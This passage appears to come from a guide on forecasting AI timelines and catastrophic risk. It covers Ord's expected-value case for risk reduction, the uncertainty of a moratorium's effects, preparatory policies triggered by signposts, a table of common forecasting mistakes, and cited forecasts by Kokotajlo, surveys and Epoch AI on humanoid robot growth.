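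Ord replies that the stakes are enormous. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. By that reckoning, a policy that lowered the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, enough to justify a very large budget.

That calculation works only if the policy lowers the risk. If the policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by that much and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average benefit falls to a fifth of the original figure, or 160,000 lives. If the chances are reversed, the policy does harm on average. For something as disruptive as a moratorium, uncertainty about whether it would raise or lower the risk is a stronger objection than its cost.

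It is a much weaker objection to measures that would be useful anyway. Mapping which jobs the AI supply chain still needs people for, securing robots' software updates, and screening orders for dangerous genetic material would all be worth doing even if self-sufficient AI took fifty years to arrive. A government can prepare costlier measures in advance and adopt them when a signpost passes its threshold. The threshold has to leave enough time to act, so a measure that takes four years to put in place needs a signpost that appears at least four years before the danger.

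### Common mistakes

Most of these mistakes leave visible signs in the forecast.

| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Adding the middle estimates of the stages | The total looks precise and is often too early. In the example without overlap, the middle values add up to 21 years but the median is 23. |
| Giving one year without a range | Listeners take it for a deadline. |
| Comparing different events | Two medians are decades apart although the forecasters expect much the same future. |
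| Mistaking the wording of a question for evidence | The date moves when someone rephrases the question. |
| Extending a trend from a tiny base | The forecast needs more parts than the world can make. |
| Treating a capability as a catastrophe | The forecast has a date for the machines but no estimate of what they would do. |
| Choosing a convenient date because nobody knows | The plan fails completely if AI arrives five years earlier. |

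A single year leaves out much of a forecast. According to Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

Definitions and wording can matter even more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the medians for the two kinds of full automation were 69 years apart, according to Sarma and colleagues, and rephrasing a question about the same event moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. A shift of that size is as long as the whole wait many sceptics expect, so we can't use a survey median of 2040 to decide between 2030 and 2050.

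Humanoid robot production had been doubling every six months, and Epoch AI found that extending the trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. It calls this highly speculative because the trend started from a tiny base of a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Epoch AI puts more trust in the growth of four-legged robots, whose numbers double every ten months and which already do paid work in inspection and security.
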